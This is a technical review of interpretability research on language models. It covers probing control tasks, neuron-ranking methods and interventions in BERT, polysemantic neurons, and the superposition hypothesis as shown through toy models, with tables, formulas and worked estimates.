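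Control tasks have critics too. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) argues that they don't resemble language because the best model for them is a pure memoriser. In a control task "love" always has the same tag, whereas in real text it is sometimes a noun and sometimes a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe that scored 74.48% on the control task, only 19.80 points below its score on real part-of-speech tagging. Judged by this gap, its selectivity, it was the worst probe in the study, although the study's other evidence suggested otherwise. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes measuring how many bits it takes to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. By this measure, a mapping that is hard to learn counts against the representation even if the probe eventually learns it.

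Control tasks are still in use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents selectivity as a standard check on probes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts control tasks to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Its probes predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will succeed in an experiment. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by using only a state's position. To test for this, one control gives every state at a position the same random label, and another shuffles the real labels within each position. Random tags for words would have missed this shortcut, because a control task only rules out the shortcut it imitates.

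### Random neurons

If neurons chosen at random did as well as the top-ranked ones, the ranking would mean little. Durrani and colleagues tested this by masking all but a fifth of the neurons, without retraining the probe. For BERT, the percentages of words labelled correctly were:

| Task | All neurons | Top 20% | Random 20% | Bottom 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 96.04 | 90.16 | 28.45 | 16.86 |
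| Semantic tags | 92.09 | 84.32 | 64.28 | 59.02 |
| Chunking | 95.01 | 89.01 | 75.83 | 66.82 |
| CCG supertags | 92.16 | 75.13 | 71.11 | 59.13 |

The part-of-speech probe depends on a fairly small group of neurons, and a random fifth of the network misses most of them. The CCG probe spreads its weight so widely that almost any large sample of neurons is enough. Suppose 100 neurons each add 0.1 to the score of the right label and 0.05 to the score of a wrong one, for totals of 10 and 5. A random fifth of the network keeps about 20 of these neurons, and the right label still scores higher, 2 to 1. If the right label's score came from a single neuron, a random fifth would miss it four times out of five. Durrani and colleagues concluded that information about a complex task like CCG is more distributed across the network, which makes it redundant.

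The probes' penalties could produce some of this contrast, because the L1 penalty was a hundred times stronger for part-of-speech tagging than for CCG, and a stronger penalty concentrates the weight on fewer neurons. The results also depend on the model. With the same part-of-speech penalties, a random fifth of XLNet's neurons scored 58.17%, twice the score of a random fifth of BERT's. On CCG, the ranking made almost no difference in Transformer-ELMo (71.31% for the top fifth, 68.23% for a random fifth and 67.11% for the bottom fifth), but a large one in ELMo (68.19%, 41.17% and 30.32%). So supertags are not evenly spread in every network, though a fifth of ELMo is only about 614 neurons, compared with nearly 2,000 for BERT.

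The low random score on part-of-speech tagging also doesn't show that BERT stores parts of speech in few neurons, because the probe was not retrained. In *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) trained new classifiers on neurons from one BERT layer at a time. Each classifier detected a single part of speech, and half of the examples belonged to it, so guessing would score 50%. With 30 random neurons out of 768, the average accuracy was 81%, and with 100 it was 92%. The best ranking method reached 95% with 30 neurons and 98% with 100, so its advantage over random neurons shrank from 14 points to 6.

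Fan and colleagues attribute the high random scores to the classifier's capacity to memorise the task. But the scores would be the same if information about parts of speech were spread over many neurons, and accuracy alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

### A good classifier can hide a bad ranking

The Qatar group ranked neurons with one probe and tested the ranking with another of the same kind. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, object that the resulting accuracy depends on two things, the quality of the ranking and the quality of the classifier. Suppose that method A has a strong classifier but a poor ranking, and method B has the reverse, with these made-up accuracies:

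| | A's ranking | B's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| A's classifier | 88 | 93 |
| B's classifier | 75 | 82 |

Both classifiers do better with method B's neurons than with method A's. But when each method is judged by its own classifier, A scores 88 and B scores 82, which makes A's neurons look better chosen.

To pull the two apart, Antverg and Belinkov combined two classifiers with three rankings. The classifiers were the linear probe of Dalvi and colleagues and the Gaussian probe of Torroba Hennigen and colleagues. Each produced one ranking, and the third, called Probeless, uses no classifier. For each value z of an attribute, such as past or present for tense, it averages the activations of all the words with that value. If q(n, z) is neuron n's average, the neuron's score is

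r(n) = Σ |q(n, z) − q(n, z′)|, summed over all pairs of values z and z′

A neuron that averages 0.9 on past-tense verbs and 0.2 on present-tense ones scores 0.7. If the language also has a future tense, and the neuron averages 0.4 on it, the differences between the three pairs of tenses add up to a score of 0.7 + 0.5 + 0.2 = 1.4. The score takes almost no computation, but it doesn't account for how much a neuron varies among words of the same tense. A neuron with large, noisy activations can therefore outrank one that separates the tenses cleanly.

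They tested nine languages and thirteen grammatical attributes in layers 2, 7 and 12 of multilingual BERT. Not every language has every attribute, which left 156 combinations of language, attribute and layer. For each one they tried the three rankings, the same rankings reversed, and a random order. In almost half of the combinations, every ranking beat the random order and the random order beat every reversed ranking, as one would hope, whichever classifier they used.

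The remaining combinations fell into two groups. In the first, which included most of the part-of-speech combinations, the Gaussian classifier with a random or even a reversed ranking eventually overtook the linear classifier with its own best neurons. The Gaussian classifier was also less selective, which suggests that it memorised words. Memorising helps with parts of speech because so many of the words are pronouns, determiners and the like. In the second group, the activations fitted the Gaussian assumption so poorly that the linear classifier did better with random neurons than the Gaussian one did with its best. The Gaussian classifier sometimes scored lower than always guessing the most common value would.

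The rankings were still informative, since each classifier usually did best with a ranking in its proper order, worse with random neurons, and worst with the ranking reversed. But when the sets were small, the linear classifier did better with the Gaussian ranking than with its own. The Qatar group's 400 neurons for part of speech are therefore the smallest sufficient set along one ranking, and a better ranking might need fewer. Finding the best set of a given size is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in general, and such counts are at best upper limits on the number of neurons a probe needs.

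### Encoded information and used information

Even a perfect ranking would only show where a probe can find information, and the model's later layers might ignore that information. Antverg and Belinkov therefore changed the top-ranked neurons inside multilingual BERT, ran the remaining layers, and checked which words the model predicted in English, Spanish and French. They counted all errors, and separately those that changed only the attribute in question, such as tense when "makes" became "made". A high share of the second kind would mean that the model uses these neurons for that attribute and little else.

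Setting neurons to zero had very little effect. In most cases the model made no additional errors until about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, had been zeroed. The wrong outputs were then mostly common words such as "and", followed by meaningless punctuation as more neurons were zeroed. The choice of ranking hardly mattered, and in some cases zeroing the lowest-ranked neurons first worked better than starting from the top. These results may be weaker evidence of redundancy than they seem, because no words were hidden from the model. Reproducing a visible word may take much less of the vector than predicting a missing one.

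They had more success with shifting the neurons towards another value of the attribute. To turn value z into z′, they changed each selected activation h(n) to

h(n) + α(n) · (q(n, z′) − q(n, z))

where α(n) is 8 for the top-ranked neuron and falls to 0 for the lowest. Shifting the top 50 Probeless neurons for Spanish gender in layer 2 caused errors on 49% of the words, and on 37% of the words only the gender changed. Zeroing the same 50 neurons caused errors on 1%, none of them of the intended kind.

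The next table gives the share of words for which only the intended attribute changed in layer 2. The numbers in brackets are how many neurons had been shifted when shifting more stopped helping.

| Attribute | Linear ranking | Gaussian ranking | Probeless ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| Spanish number | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish gender | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
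| French tense | 10% (110) | 1% (90) | 13% (70) |
| English number | 4% (70) | 2% (60) | 6% (90) |

The Gaussian ranking was the best for small sets of neurons in the probing tests but the worst here. Probeless usually trailed the other two rankings in probing but did best in most of these experiments. Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the neurons that encode an attribute overlap with the ones the model uses for it, but are not the same.

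Probeless succeeds partly because the test favors it. It ranks neurons by how much their average activations differ between attribute values, and the intervention moves each neuron in proportion to that same difference. For an attribute with two values, no other choice of 50 neurons would move the vector further. Antverg and Belinkov found the same flaw in probing, where the test also resembles one of the methods it compares. The linear and Gaussian rankings don't have this advantage, so the contrast between them is more informative. In XLM-R, another multilingual model, the linear ranking did about as well as Probeless.

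The size of the shifts also limits what they show. Suppose a neuron averages 0.1 on masculine words and 0.3 on feminine ones. With α at 8, the shift raises its activation on a masculine word from 0.1 to 1.7, far above what is typical for a feminine word. Antverg and Belinkov got few of the intended changes with smaller values of α. The results therefore show that later layers respond to large changes in these neurons, but not that those layers normally rely on the neurons.

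For these reasons, 400 is the number of neurons that a linear probe needed for part of speech, not the number that BERT uses. Changing a model's output can take far fewer neurons, as Bau and colleagues had already found with the tense neuron in their LSTM. In CamemBERT, a French-only model, shifting ten neurons in layer 2 changed the grammatical number, and nothing else, of 51% of the words.

### How far the methods agree

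Because nobody knows which neurons are the right ones for a property, Fan and colleagues compared ranking methods by how much they agree. They treated neurons that several methods pick as more likely to be informative, and tested six methods on BERT, RoBERTa and XLM-R:

- Probeless, the difference between averages.
- IoU, which scores the overlap between the words that strongly activate a neuron and the words that have the property.
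- Three linear probes that differ only in their penalty, which is L1, L2 or both. The version with both is the Qatar group's Linguistic Correlation Analysis.
- The Gaussian probe.

They report that the methods share over 60% of their top neurons, but this is true only of the most similar pairs. Probeless and Linguistic Correlation Analysis overlapped by up to 66% in BERT, and Linguistic Correlation Analysis and the L1 probe by up to 64%. The averages are much lower. To calculate them, Fan and colleagues divided the number of neurons on both methods' lists by the number on either list, so two lists of 30 that share 13 neurons score 13/47, or 0.28. Each method's average overlap with the others, for parts of speech in BERT, was:

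| Method | Average overlap |
|---|---|
| Probeless | 0.269 |
| Linguistic Correlation Analysis | 0.258 |
| L1 probe | 0.240 |
| L2 probe | 0.177 |
| IoU | 0.156 |
| Gaussian probe | 0.086 |
| Random neurons | 0.021 |

The neuron lists from all six methods overlap more than chance would produce, so the methods are detecting a real signal. But even Probeless, the most typical method, shares well under half of its list with another method on average. The L2 probe overlapped with the other methods by at most 29%, although it differs from two of them only in its penalty. Changing only the penalty can therefore produce a mostly different set of neurons for the same property in the same layer.

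Agreement between methods doesn't prove them correct either, and Fan and colleagues warn that a group of similar methods could outvote a better one. Half of the methods they compare are versions of the same linear probe. Probeless and the penalised probes both favour neurons with large activations, which could explain some of their overlap. Agreement also depended on the layer. On a version of the score that accounts for neuron order, Linguistic Correlation Analysis fell from 0.544 in BERT's layer 6 to 0.391 in layer 12, while Probeless stayed nearly level. Fan and colleagues attribute the drop to strong correlations between neurons in the last layer.

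They also acknowledge that none of the six methods explicitly looks for superposition, and that methods like Probeless cannot identify neurons with several functions. All six start from a linguistic label and score each neuron against it, so a neuron that responded to both interjections and something unrelated would appear on the list for interjections with no sign of its other role.

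## From 2020: polysemantic neurons and the superposition hypothesis

Researchers who study image models started from individual neurons rather than labels, and looked at everything that activated each one. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, did this for an image classifier called InceptionV1. Many of its neurons were easy to describe. Some detect curves at a particular angle, and one detects dog heads. But neuron 4e:55 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Images generated to activate it as strongly as possible showed whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, so the neuron isn't responding to some quality that cats and cars share. Olah and colleagues called neurons like this polysemantic.

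Whether two things are unrelated is partly a judgement. A well-known neuron in the human brain responded to pictures of both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow, but the two acted together in *Friends*.

Polysemantic neurons make a network's computation hard to trace. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another neuron with five meanings, one weight stands for 25 connections. Olah and colleagues suggested that these neurons arise because a network spreads a feature over many neurons, presumably to fit more features into the neurons it has. They called this superposition.

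A similar idea already existed for fixed word vectors like GloVe's. Arora and others (2018) proved, for a simplified model of how text arises, that the vector of a word with several meanings is approximately a sum of one vector per meaning, with larger weights for more common meanings. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Arora's group recovered the separate vectors with sparse coding, which represents each data point as a sum of a few directions from a longer learned list. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "tie", whose main components lie close to words for clothing and for competition records.

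### A network that stores more features than it has dimensions

Nobody has a list of the features in a trained language model, so it is hard to check whether they outnumber the neurons. Elhage and colleagues avoided this problem in *Toy Models of Superposition* by inventing the features themselves. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. Feature i is 0 with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze the n numbers into m dimensions, where m is smaller than n, and then recover them:

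h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

W is a matrix with one column per feature. The column W_i is the direction that stands for feature i in the m-dimensional space, and h is the sum of the directions of all the active features, each multiplied by its value. To read feature i back, the network compares h with W_i, adds a constant b_i (the bias), and replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU). Written out for one feature, this is

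x′_i = ReLU(Σ (W_i · W_j) · x_j + b_i), summed over all features j

If all the directions were at right angles, only the term for feature i itself would survive. The other terms are interference, the error that other active features cause. Training minimises

loss = Σ I_i · (x_i − x′_i)², summed over all features i and all inputs

where I_i is the importance of feature i. It represents how much the rest of a real network would suffer from an error in that feature.

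For comparison, Elhage and colleagues trained the same network without the ReLU. It always kept the m most important features and dropped the rest. In such a linear network, storing an extra feature always adds at least as much loss through interference as it removes, however rare the features are.

### Five features as a pentagon

With the ReLU, the network can store five features in two dimensions by pointing their directions at the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart, so their cosine is 0.31. Directions two corners apart are at 144 degrees, with a cosine of −0.81. Suppose that all directions have length 1 and that only feature 1 is active, with value 1:

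| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 | Feature 4 | Feature 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| WᵀWx | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| After a bias of −0.31 | 0.69 | 0 | −1.12 | −1.12 | 0 |
| After the ReLU | 0.69 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The ReLU alone removes the negative interference. Removing the positive interference on the two neighbours requires a negative bias, which also lowers the correct output from 1 to 0.69. The network can compensate by lengthening its feature directions. With a length of 1.20 and a bias of −0.45, feature 1 comes out at 1 and the others at 0. This correction is exact only when the feature's value is 1. A value of 0.5 comes out at 0.28, and any value below 0.31 comes out at 0. In practice, trained networks learn a small negative bias that removes only some of the interference.

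The scheme breaks down when several features are active together. With the lengthened directions and every active feature at 1, the outputs are:

| Active features | Output for features 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 2 (neighbours) | 1.45, 1.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| 1 and 3 (not neighbours) | 0, 0.45, 0, 0, 0 |
| All five | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When two neighbouring features are active, the network's output includes the right features, but their values are too high. When features 1 and 3 are active, the output omits both and includes feature 2, which is absent from the input. When all five are active, their directions cancel and h is zero, as it is when no feature is active, so no method of reading h could tell the two inputs apart.

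Whether these errors matter depends on how often features are active at the same time. If each of five features is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, two or more are active together on only 2.3% of inputs. If each is active on half of inputs, two or more are active together on 81%.

### Sparsity and importance

Elhage and colleagues trained this network on five features of unequal importance. What it learned depended on the sparsity:

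| Sparsity | What the network stores in two dimensions |
|---|---|
| None (features always active) | The two most important features, each with its own dimension |
| 80% | The four most important features, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions |
| 90% | All five, as a pentagon |

The smallest version of the problem shows why. Take two features that are either 0 or 1, each active with probability p, and a single dimension to hold them. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I. There are three sensible solutions, and their expected losses are easy to calculate:

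- Keep the first feature and always output 0 for the second. The loss is I · p.
- Keep the second and always output 0 for the first. The loss is p.
- Store both in opposite directions, W = (1, −1). Then h is 1 if only the first is active and −1 if only the second is, and the ReLU reads either one perfectly. If both are active they cancel, and the network misses both. The loss is (1 + I) · p².

Sharing is best when p is below both I/(1 + I) and 1/(1 + I). For two equally important features, p must be below 0.5. If one is ten times as important as the other, p must be below 0.09. The exact thresholds would shift if the network output a dropped feature's average instead of 0, but sharing would still be best when features are rare, and features of similar importance would not need to be as rare.

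As p passes the threshold, the second feature's weight in the best solution jumps from 0 to −1, which Elhage and colleagues call a phase change. They found similar boundaries in trained networks when they varied the sparsity and the second feature's importance, from a tenth to ten times that of the first. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath added a case their calculation had left out. In a version without the bias, when features are frequent and both matter, the best network can store a single blend of the two.

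Shi and colleagues use the same pair of features to show that how well a feature can be recovered depends on the readout. A readout with the ReLU explains 1 − p/(1 − p) of a feature's variance, which is 95% when p is 5%. The best linear readout explains only 50%, however rare the features are. A linear probe can therefore score badly on a feature that the network has stored well.

The same pattern held in networks with 20 features and five dimensions, where the least important features began to share dimensions first as sparsity rose and the most important did so last. Frequency had a similar effect. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature in a pentagon more frequent, the directions of the other four moved away from it, and when they made it rarer, the others moved closer. Once it was rare enough, the network stopped representing it and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs.

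The toy model therefore predicts that frequent and important features will get their own dimensions, that rarer and less important ones will share dimensions, and that the network will not store the rarest at all. Most features in a language model may be rare. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models have information about people with a modest public presence, including the researchers themselves, who presumably come up in far fewer than one in a million tokens.

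Which features share a dimension depends on which ones occur together. Where they could, the toy networks used perpendicular directions for features that often occurred together, since interference between them would cause errors on many inputs. They tended to use opposite directions for features that never did. If real networks do the same, a polysemantic neuron should tend to respond to several things that rarely appear in the same text or image.

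### How much of a dimension a feature gets

If features share dimensions, we can calculate what fraction each one has. Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

D_i = |W_i|² / Σ (Ŵ_i · W_j)², summed over all features j

where Ŵ_i is W_i scaled to length 1. The denominator grows with every other feature that overlaps with feature i. A feature at right angles to all others has D = 1. In an opposite pair, each has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In the pentagon, each has 1/(1 + 2 · 0.31² + 2 · 0.81²) = 2/5, and five times 2/5 gives the two dimensions available.

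In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the fraction of a dimension given to each feature clustered around 3/4, 2/3, 1/2, 2/5 and 3/8 as sparsity changed. Each fraction corresponds to a regular arrangement of features, such as a triangle for 2/3. The average stayed at two features per dimension over a wide range of sparsity, because pairs of features pointing in opposite directions are so effective. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these arrangements were partly a peculiarity of their model.

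Scherlis and others (2022) defined the same quantity without reference to any particular shape and called it capacity. Shi and colleagues report that Scherlis and others proved that the capacities of all features together never exceed the number of dimensions, so a network has a limited total to divide among its features. In their simplified model, the best division is the one where moving a little capacity from one feature to another would no longer lower the loss. Very important features get a full dimension, unimportant ones get nothing, and those in between may get a fraction.

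Whether that middle group exists depends on a statistic called kurtosis, the average of a feature's fourth power divided by the square of its average square:

kurtosis = E[f⁴] / (E[f²])²

A bell curve has a kurtosis of 3. Above 3, some features share dimensions, and below 3, every feature gets either a whole dimension or none. For example, a feature that is +1 or −1 with probability p/2 each, and otherwise 0, has a kurtosis of p/p² = 1/p. It passes the threshold when it is active on fewer than a third of inputs, and at 5% its kurtosis is 20. This explains why sparsity favours sharing, but the threshold and the shapes are specific to this model, in which overlapping features tend to form one large group rather than the small polygons found in the ReLU network.

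### When the toy network has neurons

The vector h in these experiments, like the residual stream, has no preferred axes. To study neurons in the circuits sense, Elhage and colleagues also applied the ReLU to the hidden layer, h = ReLU(Wx), which gives h a privileged basis like that of a transformer's MLP.

With ten features and five neurons, features now lined up with neurons. When features were frequent, each neuron was monosemantic, representing one feature. As features became sparser, more neurons became polysemantic, and some networks contained both kinds.

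They then trained a network to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 neurons. Computing |x| as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) takes two neurons per feature, so without sharing, 40 neurons could handle only 20 features. When the features were sparse, the network handled more features than it had neurons by using neurons that responded to more than one feature. So networks can compute in superposition as well as store features in it, at least for a function this simple.

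Many of the mixed neurons had one main feature with a large weight and others with small weights. Such a neuron's strongest activations would nearly all come from its main feature, and its weaker ones from a mixture. A researcher who looked only at the inputs that activate it most would conclude that it had a single meaning. Elhage and colleagues note that researchers have found this pattern in real language models, but say it is very unclear how much of the toy model's behaviour carries over.

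### Other reasons for a neuron to have several meanings

Researchers observe polysemanticity when they look at what activates a neuron. Superposition is a claim about feature directions, and neurons don't appear in its definition. Under the definition that Shi and colleagues adopt, every feature's direction must overlap with that of at least one other, and a single decoder must be able to recover all the features to a stated accuracy. Word vectors can meet both conditions even though they have no privileged neurons.

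Bolukbasi and others (2021) looked at the examples that most strongly activate randomly chosen directions, and found coherent patterns in them about as often as in the top examples for real neurons. Coherent patterns in a neuron's top examples are therefore weak evidence about what it does, whether they seem to show one meaning or several.

Once we are sure that a neuron has several meanings, there are at least four explanations besides superposition.

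**Rotated features.** Features can be at right angles to one another, and so not interfere, without lining up with the neurons, like the verb and capital-letter features after the 45-degree rotation. This is a natural explanation for polysemantic hidden-state neurons, because the architecture barely favours their axes. It is less natural for MLP neurons, where the nonlinear function encourages features to line up with neurons. It also covers at most 768 features in a 768-dimensional layer, because only that many directions can all be at right angles to one another.

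A network can represent a quantity without giving it a single direction. Suppose a network uses two neurons to place the twelve months around a circle, so that each neuron is high for about half the year. A researcher who counts every month as a feature would see twelve features in two dimensions and conclude that they are in superposition, but one could equally say that the network represents a single circular quantity. Shi and colleagues cite work on trained language models that found quantities lying along curves and concepts that take up several dimensions.

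Neuroscientists have a further reason to expect mixed responses. A weighted sum of a "verb" neuron and a "capital letter" neuron cannot detect words that have exactly one of the two properties. Adding a third neuron that responds only when both are present solves this, because verb + capital − 2 · both is 1 for those words and 0 for all others. Rigotti and others (2013) found that such nonlinear mixing raises the number of dimensions that brain activity uses, so a linear readout can make more distinctions. Superposition, by contrast, mixes features to fit them into fewer dimensions.

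**Redundancy from training noise.** Dropout encourages a network to keep several copies of a feature. If a network with 20 neurons spreads each of ten features over four neurons, the average neuron serves two features, even though there are twice as many neurons as features. Features that share neurons can still be at right angles, as are two features stored across two neurons as (1, 1) and (1, −1).

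Lecomte and others (2024) found that neurons can become polysemantic by chance, even in networks with at least as many neurons as features. A network's random initial weights can put several features closest to the same neuron, and if training rewards sparse activations or adds noise, those features may never separate. If each of 100 features settles on one of 1,000 neurons at random, about five of the 4,950 pairs of features will share a neuron, even though at least 900 neurons stay free. Lecomte and others worked out the mechanism in simplified networks and also observed it in trained ones.

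Superposition is the only one of these explanations in which features outnumber dimensions, so the most direct evidence for it would be reading more features from a layer than the layer has dimensions. Neither rotation nor chance would explain that result. Finding many neurons with several meanings would not settle the question.

### The hypothesis in 2026

Bereska and Gavves (2024) discuss rotation, training noise and superposition as competing explanations of polysemanticity and adopt superposition as a working hypothesis. Shi and colleagues (2026) conclude that researchers have not measured how much each explanation contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also lists superposition among the field's "core hypotheses". Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) treat superposition as a hypothesis too, although their work depends on it. In *Scaling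 Monosemanticity*, they present their method for extracting features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet as the natural approach if one believes the hypothesis.

The mathematics has advanced further than the measurements. Ivanitskiy and colleagues study the toy network's formula when features are either on or off, and ask when its output is positive for exactly the active features. The pentagon guarantees this only when one feature is active at a time, and no bias would fix the failure for features 1 and 3. In larger spaces, if the directions are spread out as evenly as possible, the network can identify any combination of active features, provided the number active stays within a limit that grows like √d, where d is the number of dimensions. If the features are active at random and a few failures are acceptable, the limit can grow like d/log n for n features, which is almost as fast as d. Quadrupling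 the dimensions therefore doubles the guaranteed limit, but nearly quadruples the limit when a few failures are acceptable.

According to Shi and colleagues, Garg and others (2026) proved that if a single linear readout is to recover every combination of k active features, the number of dimensions must grow roughly as k². A slower method that searches for the sparsest explanation of each vector needs only about k times a logarithmic factor. Adler and Shavit (2024) showed that computing new features is more demanding than storing existing ones. For one family of logical functions and a network of fixed depth, m neurons can compute at most on the order of m²/log m outputs, while m dimensions can store exponentially many features.

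All these results assume that the feature directions are known or that someone can design them. In a trained model nobody knows them, and it isn't settled what counts as a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining features as properties that people can understand, but this would exclude anything a network discovers that we don't yet understand. They preferred to define a feature as something that a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron, though they admit this is slightly circular. Until researchers agree on a definition, they can't agree on whether a layer with 3,072 neurons holds more than 3,072 features.

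Other evidence comes from changing the number of neurons and seeing whether mixing declines. Elhage and colleagues predicted that mixture-of-experts models should have less superposition, because they activate only some of their neurons for each input and so can have more of them. Shi and colleagues found no direct test of this, but they report a related experiment by Kong and others (2026), who split neurons into several sparser ones while keeping the number of nonzero weights the same. On logical tasks this reduced measures of polysemanticity and raised accuracy, most of all where neurons had the most features to handle. This is expected if a shortage of neurons caused much of the mixing, but it doesn't rule out chance, because features also collide by chance less often when there are more neurons.

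## How superposition would explain the BERT-era results

The toy networks show that superposition can happen, but they don't establish that it happened in BERT. The toy-network and BERT results come from research communities that had little contact. According to *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024), NLP researchers had been studying the insides of neural language models since about 2016. The researchers who coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" started with image classifiers in 2020 and turned to language models in 2021, without engaging with the NLP researchers already studying them. Saphra and Wiegreffe list the neuron studies by Dalvi, Durrani and Bau alongside the later work on polysemantic neurons, and observe that the newer community has many of the same difficulties with single neurons but takes a particular interest in resolving polysemanticity.

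### Superposition in the MLP and in the hidden state

The MLP has a privileged basis and the hidden state barely has one, so different findings need explaining in each. In the MLP, the mixed neurons need explaining. In the hidden state, Gurnee and colleagues expect features to line up with neurons only through quirks of the optimizer, so a property spread over hundreds of neurons is unsurprising with or without superposition, and the focused properties need explaining.

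The MLP and the hidden state can also differ in whether they have superposition at all. Suppose each of the 3,072 MLP neurons in one BERT layer stood for exactly one feature. No MLP neuron would be polysemantic, but the layer would add 3,072 feature directions to a hidden state with 768 dimensions, where at most 768 directions can be at right angles to each other. The features would have to overlap there. We therefore can't infer superposition in the hidden states that the BERT-era papers measured from a count of polysemantic MLP neurons, or the reverse.

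### A small set of neurons is enough

A part-of-speech probe on 400 of BERT's 9,984 neurons came within 0.2 points of a probe on all of them. BERT may have neurons that specialise in grammar, but a few hundred neurons would also be enough if it instead spread every feature over a whole layer. The rough estimate below, which does not come from any of these studies, shows why.

Suppose a layer has 768 neurons and each feature points in a random direction of length 1, so its component on each neuron is typically about 1/√768 in size. On a given word, 20 features besides the one we want to read are active at strength 1. To read our feature from m randomly chosen neurons, we multiply each neuron's activation by the feature's component on that neuron, add the products, and scale the sum by 768/m. The scaling makes our feature contribute about 1 when it is present.

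Each of the other active features adds an error. On a single neuron, the product of two features' shares averages zero and has a variance of 1/768². Adding up m of these products gives m/768², and the scaling multiplies this by (768/m)², which leaves 1/m. With 20 other features, the interference has a standard deviation of

√(20/m)

Suppose the feature counts as present whenever the reading is above 0.5, and the interference roughly follows a bell curve. The last column of the table gives the interference for features that are at right angles to one another but not aligned with the neurons, for which the formula becomes √(20 · (1/m − 1/768)).

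| Neurons read | Interference, random directions | Correct yes-or-no decisions | Interference, directions at right angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.41 | 64% | 1.40 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 87% | 0.42 |
| 400 | 0.22 | 99% | 0.15 |
| 768 | 0.16 | 99.9% | 0 |

So we can read a feature that has no special neurons from a few hundred arbitrary ones, and a small sufficient set does not prove that BERT localises anything. Similarly, in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, a random 10% of a layer's neurons reproduced the layer's arrangement of images with a CKA similarity above 90%, in an image network trained to resist adversarial inputs. That paper describes the features as replicated across the layer, but in the estimate above a random sample works even though no neuron copies another.

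One could object that the ranking must mean something, because top-ranked neurons do better than random ones. They would do better here too. A random direction has larger shares on some neurons than on others, by luck. The 30 neurons with the largest shares hold about 23% of the direction's squared length, while 30 random ones hold about 4%. If s is the fraction that the chosen neurons hold, the interference is √(20/(768 · s)). Fan and colleagues ran a comparable experiment on single layers of BERT, with classifiers that detected one part of speech at a time:

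| Neurons from one layer | Random neurons, measured | Random neurons, estimated | Best ranking, measured | Largest shares, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 81% | 73% | 95% | 93% |
| 100 | 92% | 87% | 98% | 99% |

The match is rough, and the assumed number of active features, 20, could easily be wrong by a factor of two. A trained classifier can also learn to correct for some of the interference, which may be why the measured results for random neurons are better. Still, a layer with no specialised neurons would give similar results.

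Much smaller sets would be harder to explain this way, because the ten neurons with the largest shares would give the correct decision only 84% of the time. Durrani and colleagues reported in 2023 that determiners needed as few as ten neurons, but that count comes from the weights of a probe over all layers, so it doesn't measure how accurately ten neurons identify a determiner.

The estimate doesn't depend on the total number of features, which could be 500 or 500,000 as long as about 20 others are active at a time. When a probe reads only a small set of neurons, overlapping directions also cause almost the same interference as directions at right angles, and the difference becomes clear only when the probe reads nearly the whole layer. Researchers would therefore have to rotate the axes and count again to find out whether BERT localises a property, and read more than 768 features from one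 layer to find out whether its features are in superposition.

### What happens when researchers rotate the axes

Rotating the axes loses no information, so the test is whether a property needs a different number of axes afterwards. If it needs 40 neurons before the rotation and 40 rotated axes after it, the original neurons had no special role. The BERT-era studies instead compared top-ranked neurons with random and bottom-ranked ones.

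Researchers had tried rotation on image networks before BERT, with conflicting results. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) compared the images that most strongly activated individual units with those that most strongly activated random directions. Both sets looked equally meaningful, which suggested that units were no better than random directions for inspecting a network. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) counted the units that matched labelled concepts instead of relying on visual impressions. Rotating the 256 units of one layer of AlexNet, an image classifier, significantly reduced that count.

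The effect of rotation seems to depend on whether a nonlinear function acts on the units. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (2022) repeated the rotation experiment on layers with no activation function. In two image networks, a modified ResNet-50 and a ConvNeXt, rotation did not make the units less interpretable. BERT's hidden state is more like these layers than like the AlexNet layer, which suggests that rotating it would change little.

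The closest test on language models, *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), covers the residual streams of twelve models, including GPT-2, LLaMA-3.2, Qwen-3 and Pythia, but not BERT. For each target, such as a neuron in another model, the researchers found the single neuron that correlated with it most strongly on one set of sentences, then measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated the procedure after randomly rotating the axes. With Pythia-160M as the reference, the average correlation with neurons in other models was 0.27 on the original axes and 0.25 on the rotated ones. The difference was small, but the correlation was higher on the original axes for all twelve pairs of models.

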